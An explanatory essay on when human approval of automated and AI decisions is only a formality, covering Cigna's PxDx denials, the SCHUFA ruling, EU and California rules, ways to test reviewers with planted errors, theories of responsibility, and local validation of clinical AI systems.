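A software check is less reassuring when the design it approves came from a search through many candidates. Suppose analysis software passes every safe design and wrongly passes 1% of unsafe ones. Experienced engineers submit 10,000 designs, of which 9,500 are safe. The software passes those and 5 of the 500 unsafe ones, so about one approved design in 1,900 is unsafe. Now suppose an AI system generates 10,000 unusual candidates, of which only 500 are safe. The software passes those and 95 of the 9,500 unsafe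 ones, so almost one in six approved designs is unsafe. If the system then picks the lightest approved design, the risk may be greater still, because designs that lack necessary steel are often lighter.

If a second check also wrongly passes 1% of unsafe designs, and its errors are independent of the first check's, only about one of the 95 gets through. This is a strong argument for requiring independent checks of generated designs, even for structures that would not otherwise need them. The benefit shrinks if both checks use the same assumptions about loads or connections, and it could disappear if the second checker relies on the same AI.

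Physical tests avoid some of these shared assumptions. A manufacturer that will make thousands of copies of a generated bracket can load several until they break. A stadium roof is usually one of a kind, so engineers can't test it that way, but they can load parts of it, test a scale model in a wind tunnel, and measure how far the finished roof sags. As the Hartford roof showed, measuring the sag helps only if somebody acts on the result. Engineers also can't learn much from it about how the roof would behave in an earthquake.

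The engineer can often avoid the problem by asking for a different design. She could tell the AI system to use repeated, regular shapes whose forces she can estimate, and to arrange them so that the roof would survive the loss of any one bar. The roof might need more steel, but she and an independent checker would have a much better chance of finding a mistake. If the client insists on the irregular roof and she can't find an adequate way to check it, she should refuse to seal it.

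## When is human approval only a formality?

Nominal sign-off is approval by a person who had no real chance to judge what they approved. An engineer who can't find a way to check an unusual roof can refuse to seal it, but that power protects the public only if she has had time to study the design and can say no without losing her job. One of the best-documented examples of nominal sign-off comes from health insurance, where the software was simple and the people signing were doctors.

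### Cigna's bulk denials

In late 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims, who had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

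The news organisation ProPublica told his story in a March 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and former employees. Cigna had listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compared claims with the list and marked mismatches for denial. Medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

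At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Reading each file for two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours, the work of nearly 30 doctors employed full time for two months.

Cigna's own estimates suggest why it didn't hire them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said that having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before denying it, as is usual, can cost a few hundred dollars. The saving therefore depended on the doctors not doing a full review.

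Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over the system, the company called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

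Part of this defence is reasonable. If specialists have written a sound list, an insurer can validate it over many claims, and reading every file may add little. But the software had already compared the procedure with the diagnosis code. A doctor who sees only those codes can confirm the mismatch but can't tell whether this patient needed the test.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If wrongly denied patients appeal at that rate, 950 of every 1,000 wrong denials stand even if every appeal succeeds.

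### What the judge made of the signature

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California partly granted the company's motion to dismiss (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge Cigna's PxDx system because they had not rebutted the company's evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. He also dismissed the demand for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

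Drozd let two claims about the review process continue. One was that Cigna had broken its duty under federal benefits law, because the plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The other relied on a California statute that allows only a licensed and competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did make the decisions. Drozd held that the plans could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

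At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), another plaintiff left in August 2026, leaving two, only one of whom still has the California claim. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, proposed a 29 October deadline for them to ask to represent other patients as a class. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. Another proposed class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

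### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

A European court has also looked beyond who formally makes a decision, but for a different reason. SCHUFA, a German company, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After it supplied negative information about a woman, called OQ in the court papers, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

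Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A bank does not necessarily avoid this restriction by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) found that the automated credit score behind a refusal can itself count as a decision.

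The court found that the article's conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The score also had a significant effect on OQ, because the German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. So when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating it already counts as an automated decision, and a bank employee's later signature doesn't change that.

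The judges also worried about who would explain the refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty under these rules to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because banks don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The bank employee is much like a doctor who approves a recommendation without seeing the reasons for it.

Under the ruling, a company may produce such a score only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must also provide safeguards, including the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the result. The data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these duties fall on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

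The ruling depends heavily on how lenders behave. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. If the banks had lent to half of the people with low scores after looking at their income, the ruling might have been different.

Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to the public employment service, whose software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Caseworkers formally decided what help to offer, and a lower court had accepted that they, not the software, made the decisions. The higher court sent the case back to establish how far the estimates determined those decisions.

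In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that handing over a formula would not be enough.

The Court of Justice has not decided whether this reasoning applies to a hospital whose doctors almost always follow an AI system. A patient could argue that it does, since a treatment recommendation can affect someone at least as much as a credit score.

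### What the law asks of the approver

SCHUFA concerns when a human approver makes no legal difference. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what an approver should be able to do. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

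These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered the scores even of physicians trained to evaluate AI output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act concentrates on makers and so neglects workplace causes of the bias. Even if a maker puts a warning on the screen, the hospital still decides how many cases a doctor must get through in a shift.

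California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and in one respect stricter. It forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A medical director who saw only billing codes would not meet that requirement. The law covers any "other software tool" as well as algorithms, so an insurer could not avoid it by calling its system something else.

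SB 1120 doesn't stop software from approving care on its own. That makes sense if the aim is to protect patients from wrongful refusals, and it leaves doctors with fewer cases to read. But the law sets no minimum time per case, so an insurer could show its doctors the whole medical record and give them ten seconds to read it. It also doesn't apply to the many employer plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

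### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that restricted fully automated decisions or required some human involvement. He argued that the evidence shows people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems without making them safer.

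For example, a benefits agency might be offered software that wrongly rejects 100 of every 1,000 applicants. The agency would normally turn it down, but the supplier promises that caseworkers will review each rejection and catch 80 of the mistakes. The agency accepts the other 20 and buys the software. If the caseworkers catch only 10, the agency wrongly rejects 90 people, using software it would not have bought without the promise of human review. Green also objects that policies relying on human review let agencies and suppliers shift the blame to the caseworkers.

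This depends on what the agency would have done without the rule. If it would have bought the software anyway, the rule does some good, because the caseworkers prevent ten wrong rejections. Green was also writing about government, and a radiologist may be better able to correct an AI than a caseworker is. But the trials in which doctors with AI did no better than AI alone suggest that expertise does not fully answer his objection.

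Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued that for oversight to work, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions.

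In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on that work and judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a signature that reduces neither is only a formality. They warn that poor design can create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They also break the overseer's task into parts that an organisation can check separately. The right information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, have the authority and skill to act, and have a workable way to intervene.

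They turned this into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can find gaps on paper, but the exercise did not measure whether organisations that fill it in prevent more harm.

### Signs of nominal sign-off

An organisation can look in its own records for several signs that approval is only a formality. The easiest to find is how long approvers spend on each file. If a file takes two minutes to read and the typical approval takes five seconds, approvers are not reading most of the files. The average time can mislead, because different habits can produce the same average. A doctor who read one file in 100 for two minutes and approved the rest instantly would average 1.2 seconds, and so would a doctor who glanced at every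 file for 1.2 seconds. The organisation should therefore look at the spread of times, though a long time may only mean that someone left the file open.

The information the approver sees matters as much. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic details such as the patient's gender. An approver who sees only the data the software used can repeat its work but won't know about any other fact that should change the answer.

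Approvers also need to be able to disagree without being penalized. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide. Smaller penalties can also discourage disagreement, such as having to write a page of reasons to reject a recommendation that takes one click to accept. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

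The override rate, the share of recommendations that approvers reject, is tempting because it is a single number. A low rate proves nothing on its own. Here are two invented reviewers who each override 1% of 1,000 recommendations:

| | Careful reviewer, accurate AI | Inattentive reviewer, poor AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 9 | 1 |
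| Errors let through | 1 | 99 |

To tell an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one, somebody has to find out how often the AI is wrong. If an independent audit shows that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override only ten, at least 90 errors are getting through. An inattentive reviewer who picks those ten at random catches only one error on average.

Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse. If managers required reviewers to override 5% of an AI's recommendations when only 1% were wrong, at least four in five overrides would reject good advice.

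The finding that banks almost always refuse people with low SCHUFA scores is ambiguous in the same way. Bank employees may be following the score without thinking, or they may have thought about it and concluded that it is usually right. This distinction matters greatly when judging whether an employee's approval was nominal, but not under Article 22, where the question is what determined the outcome.

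A more direct test is to slip known errors in among the real cases. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. An insurer could plant invented claims that deserve payment but that the system has marked for denial. If it plants 20 and a reviewer approves every denial, she probably catches fewer than 14% of such errors. Someone who caught 14% would miss all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰).

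The insurer must also count how often she rejects sound recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A reviewer's ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones can be measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects and F is the share of right ones she rejects. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the wrong recommendations and 4% of the right ones has a d′ of about 2.6. A reviewer who rejects 5% of each has a d′ of zero, so her rejection of a recommendation is no evidence that it was wrong.

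Too many planted errors can make reviewers look more reliable than they are. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for a particular kind of object missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A test in which a fifth of the cases are wrong may therefore overstate how well the same people catch the mistakes of an AI that seldom errs.

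Testing reviewers with planted errors also requires someone who knows the right answer. A hospital can put the wrong body weight into a simulated sepsis case and see whether the doctor notices. But it can't plant an error in advice based on a pattern no specialist recognises, because nobody could tell which version was wrong. A doctor who catches every wrong weight might still be unable to judge whether a patient needs less fluid, in which case her approval of that recommendation would be only a formality, even though she had checked the inputs.

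## Is it fair to hold someone accountable for what they could not check?

Suppose the sepsis doctor does everything anyone could reasonably ask. Her hospital uses the AI system because, in a randomised trial, 30% of patients treated on its advice died, compared with 36% of those given the usual treatment. The system recommends less fluid for her patient. She confirms that it has the right weight, blood pressure and laboratory results, sees no warning sign, and follows the advice, but the patient dies. Months later, the maker discovers that the system gives bad advice about people with a rare adrenal disorder. The patient had this disorder, but nobody had diagnosed it, and the usual treatment would almost certainly have saved him.

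A court would probably find that she was not negligent. Whether his family, the hospital or a licensing board could fairly hold her accountable is a moral question.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually say that people deserve praise or blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless, unless his ignorance was his own fault.

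The case for excusing the doctor can be set out in steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they controlled what caused it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing.
2. A doctor who cannot verify advice cannot know that it is wrong.
3. A doctor who can only accept or reject advice she cannot judge does not control whether it harms the patient.
4. So she does not deserve blame if the advice turns out to be wrong.
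5. It is unfair to hold people accountable for harm if they do not deserve blame for it.
6. So it is unfair to hold her accountable.

Premise 1 is widely accepted, but philosophers disagree about how much a person must know to be accountable. Some think people must foresee the kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to believe that somebody might get hurt. The sepsis doctor knew that some patients die when doctors follow the system's advice, but that can't be enough to condemn her, because more die on the usual treatment. She had no reason to think less fluid was the worse choice for this patient.

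The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also raises the question of whether, to be blameworthy, people must be aware of what makes their conduct wrong or need only be capable of realising it. The test in negligence law is only what a reasonable person would have realised, so a doctor who overlooks an absurd body weight on the screen is careless even if she never notices the mistake. The sepsis doctor is not to blame by either standard, since nothing she could see pointed to the adrenal disorder.

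Premise 2 is too broad. A warning sign can show that advice is unreliable even if the doctor can't work out the right answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people can check an AI system's sources but not the patterns of reasoning it learned in training. People can sometimes test the result without following the reasoning, though, as an engineer does when she runs an AI-generated roof design through ordinary structural software. So the premise holds only for people who have no warning sign and can test neither the reasons nor the result.

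Premise 3 depends on what the doctor is supposed to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The doctor could intervene by rejecting the advice, but she couldn't sense the one fact that should have made her reject it.

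Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The doctor could not control whether this patient would be among those the system harmed, but she could control whether she generally followed the system, and following it gave her patients a better chance of surviving. Premise 3 therefore holds for this death but not for her decision to rely on the system.

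Step 4 holds for this doctor. Premise 5 is harder to defend, because accountability includes more than blame.

### Trusting an expert one cannot check

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to trust advice you can't check. This counts against the objection that the doctor was at fault for acting on such advice. Hardwig considers a layman who hasn't done the research behind an expert's belief, couldn't do it, can't assess the evidence and may not even understand it. The layman can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for the belief. If he insists on thinking for himself about everything, his beliefs will be cruder and less reliable.

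Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data for it. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig says a layman who defers to an expert needs grounds, such as the opinion of other experts, for thinking that the expert has done the necessary research. The layman may also refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. A doctor who can't assess an AI model can ask similar questions, such as who paid for the trial and whether the maker publishes the system's failures.

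Hardwig also requires a chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence, and AI advice has more difficulty meeting this requirement. When a surgeon relies on a pathologist, the pathologist has seen the slide. If an AI system recommends less fluid because of a pattern that no specialist recognises, nobody can point to the evidence that less fluid is right for this patient. But the researchers who ran the trial have evidence that similar patients survive more often when treated according to the system's advice. The doctor can rationally trust the researchers about that and act on it, without claiming to know that the advice is right for this patient.

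In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) rejects Hardwig's view that people who believe something on an expert's word have no evidence for it. But the doctor can defend herself without settling that dispute. Hardwig accepts that well-founded trust sometimes leads to false beliefs, so the patient's death does not show that the doctor trusted the system carelessly.

### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

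If the doctor isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn make such cases more common. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what to expect, and by using the machine as instructed she accepts responsibility for the results. If it does something else, the maker is responsible. But if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour.

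Another example is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss cancer, so it sometimes reports cancer in healthy people. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias points out that if every machine came with an expert, nobody would need the machine. The same problem affects AI advice in hospitals, since a doctor who had to verify all of it would lose much of the benefit.

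Matthias also thinks that statistics about a machine's performance can't settle who is responsible, because they don't guarantee that the machine won't make a mistake. This standard is too strict for medicine. A doctor who prescribes an established drug can't predict which patient will react badly to it, but she is still responsible for deciding to prescribe it. If she decided reasonably, no one is to blame for a bad reaction, and few people find that troubling. His argument is also weaker for systems that stop learning before hospitals use them, because the maker can test the version it sells.

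Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is more worried that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, for example, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps supplying cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters.

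In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Police said the safety driver had been streaming a television programme, so she was not simply a scapegoat. Elish also accepts that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse. Her examples show people who deserved some of the blame but were given too large a share.

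Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Because of a software error, the machine showed that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the blame went to the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had already spent months looking for the cause.

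Like those technicians, the sepsis doctor had no warning sign. But her system was working as designed, and she had the formal power to reject its advice, so she might get blame that the technicians escaped.

### Tracing responsibility back

People can be responsible for a harm they could no longer prevent when it happened. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but he is to blame because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing blame on an earlier choice in this way. Similarly, a gym employee could be to blame for someone's broken arm if he had thrown away the equipment's instruction booklet without reading it.

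Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, consider a pilot whose automated system leaves him unable to avoid a collision. He is responsible if he could have checked beforehand that the system would let him do his job, and failed to. But a pilot has to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of that checking. If he wasn't at fault, responsibility may lie with them or with the designers, who have a duty not to make checking unduly difficult.

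Tracing works well if the earlier choice was careless. A doctor who starts using a chatbot to set drug doses because a colleague likes it can't excuse a later overdose by saying she had no time to check. But the sepsis doctor's hospital chose a system that had done well in a randomised trial. Tracing the sepsis doctor's decision back leads only to another reasonable decision, which the hospital made and she did not.

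It can also be hard to know how far back to trace blame. Suppose a doctor relies on an outdated trial because she deleted a notice about a software change without reading it. Some philosophers would blame her for deleting it only if she knew this was wrong. If she didn't, they would look for an earlier choice that explains her ignorance, and apply the same test to that choice. Applied strictly, this test would excuse many people whom most of us consider careless. Other philosophers avoid that result by also blaming people who could have realised that what they were doing was wrong.

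### Owing an explanation, and acting as guarantor

Premise 5 treats explaining a decision and bearing consequences for it as inseparable. The duty to explain, often called answerability, does not depend on having done anything wrong. The patient's family can fairly ask the doctor why she gave less fluid. She can tell them about the trial, the inputs she checked and the lack of warning signs. It would be unfair to expect her to explain how the system produced its advice, because she has no way to find out.

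A good explanation should affect the consequences a professional faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher P. F. Strawson's view that people resent an injury because it seems to show a lack of regard for them. Someone who explains that the injury was unforeseen and accidental shows that they did not lack that regard. If a licensing board accepted the doctor's explanation and suspended her anyway, it would be punishing her for bad luck.

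People can also agree to bear the consequences of something that isn't their fault. If you guarantee a friend's $10,000 loan and the friend defaults, you owe the money even if you couldn't have prevented it. This is fair because you knew the terms and could have refused. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result and can't blame the coin. On this view, professionals knowingly accept the risk of error when they sign or approve something.

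A doctor who approves AI advice is often in a worse position than a guarantor. If her hospital requires her to use the system, she can't easily refuse, and she may have no idea how much she could owe. Suppose the system's errors harm one patient in 1,000 and the average claim is $500,000. Each patient would add $500 to her expected liability, or $200,000 a year if she treats 400 patients annually.

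A guarantee also transfers only the debt. The lender can demand $10,000 from you but can't accuse you of failing to repay your own loan. A doctor who freely agreed to act as guarantor might therefore owe the family compensation, but that would be no reason to take away her licence.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has no meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they intend to apply to other autonomous systems as well.

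The first requirement, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. They describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A medical system could make the same kind of mistake if it learned to rely on a patient's ward instead of how ill the patient was.

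The second condition is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects. A responsibility gap can arise if programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the engineers who built a hospital's system might know that its trial included few patients with hormone disorders and assume that doctors will allow for this. The doctors might accept that the decision is theirs but believe that the system works for everyone.

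The hospital's head of intensive care, rather than the bedside doctor, could meet this condition by studying the trial, learning the system's limits and agreeing to answer for its use. If the system also responded well enough to the facts that matter, it would be under meaningful human control even though the doctor couldn't verify its advice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify how reliable a system must be, only that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Meeting both conditions wouldn't guarantee that anyone deserved blame for the death. The head of intensive care could defend adopting the system by pointing to the six fewer deaths per 100 patients.

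### What is fair and what is useful

Making somebody pay may be useful even if nobody deserves blame, and this can justify strict liability. The patient's family may need compensation whether or not anyone was careless, and people who have to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it.

Anyone with money or insurance can pay compensation, but deterrence works only on someone who can change the outcome. The sepsis doctor can't tell which of her patients have an undiagnosed adrenal disorder. If she had to pay for every error the system made, she could protect herself only by no longer following it, and 36 of every 100 patients would die instead of 30. The maker could respond to the same threat by looking for groups of patients who do badly when doctors follow the system's advice, and the hospital could test patients for the disorder once somebody had identified the problem.

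A penalty can be useful without being fair. Suspending a blameless doctor might frighten her colleagues into reading their screens more carefully and even save lives, but it would still be unjust to her. Requiring compensation is easier to justify, because it need not imply wrongdoing and insurance can spread the cost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires only a fairly simple kind of causal control, whereas criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention.

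### Where the positions diverge

None of these positions gives a good reason to blame the sepsis doctor. They differ over what she owes and who else is responsible:

| Position | What the doctor owes | Who else is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nothing | Perhaps nobody, so society bears the cost |
| Moral crumple zone | At most a share that matches her limited control | The people who designed, sold and managed the system |
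| Tracing | Nothing, unless she was careless earlier | Anyone whose earlier carelessness led to the death |
| Answerability | An explanation of why she relied on the system | Anyone who can explain the error |
| Guarantor | Compensation, if she freely agreed to bear the risk | Anyone else who accepted that risk |
| Meaningful human control | Depends on her role | Someone who understood the system and accepted responsibility for it |

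The sharpest disagreement about money is between answerability and the guarantor view. Under the guarantor view, the doctor would owe the family compensation if she had freely agreed to bear the risk, however good her explanation was, while under answerability she would owe them only an explanation.

Matthias thinks that sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible, while Elish thinks that people further from the accident often have more control than the public notices. Which of them is right about the sepsis system may depend on when the patient died. Suppose one patient in 5,000 has the adrenal disorder. A trial that treated 2,000 patients on the system's advice would probably have included nobody with the disorder, so a death soon after the trial might be nobody's fault. Once hospitals had used the system for 200,000 patients, about 40 would have had the disorder. If doctors had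 diagnosed enough of them, the maker could have found the problem by studying the deaths, and it would be much more to blame than the doctor if it never looked.

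## What could replace checking every answer?

The sepsis doctor followed a system that had done well in a randomised trial and assumed it would do as well in her hospital. A hospital can test part of that assumption before doctors act on a system's advice. In local validation, staff run the system on the records of the hospital's past patients and compare its answers with what turned out to be true.

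Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis warning model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software. Such a model can be scored by how often it ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't, so random guessing scores 50%. Epic reported scores of 76% to 83% in its own documents. In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and it scored 63%. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

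Local validation works less well for treatment advice, because past records don't show how patients would have done on a different treatment. The hospital would need to run its own trial to find out. The trial would need about 1,900 patients to detect a fall in the death rate from 36% to 30% by the usual statistical standards, and enrolling that many could take a single intensive care unit years.

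### What the average hides

A system can do well on average and badly for a small group of patients, and an update can widen the gap. In this invented example, the update improves the overall result but makes the advice worse for patients with kidney failure:

| | Patients | Right before update | Right after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 500 | 300 (60%) | 240 (48%) |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 9,200 (96.8%) | 9,300 (97.9%) |
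| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,540 (95.4%) |

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a case of this in software that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a hospital that validated only those predictions would have found nothing wrong. But hospitals were using the score to find the sickest patients, and less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

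Hospitals can look for such gaps by reporting results separately for each group, but small groups give unreliable figures. A validation study of 400 patients might include only 20 with kidney failure. If the hospital compares 40 groups, about two will look unusually bad by chance.

An AI system's results can also change when the system itself has not been modified. Clarisse de Vries and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial system for reading mammograms on three years of images from a UK screening programme. At the maker's preset threshold, the system would have called back 48% of the women for more tests, while the programme actually called back 5%. Adjusting the threshold to local images reduced the system's rate to 13%. The rate had also roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version.

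A hospital that kept counting recalls would notice a change that large within days. Monitoring whether the advice is right is harder, partly because doctors act on it. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record may look the same as the record of a false alarm. Hospitals can reduce this problem by having specialists review a sample of cases, much as lawyers sample the documents their software discards.

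### Supervising in stages

Another approach is to check every answer at first, then fewer as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026 the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients give basic health information and upload photographs of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence, but a state office can exempt companies from some state rules while it studies their products.

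ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians gradually reduce their supervision of an AI system that prescribes medication. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions each day. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne.

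Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. The true error rate could still be well above zero. If the system were wrong 3% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 100 in a row right (0.97¹⁰⁰). For an error rate p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3/n

If the physicians find no errors in n cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, or 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500.

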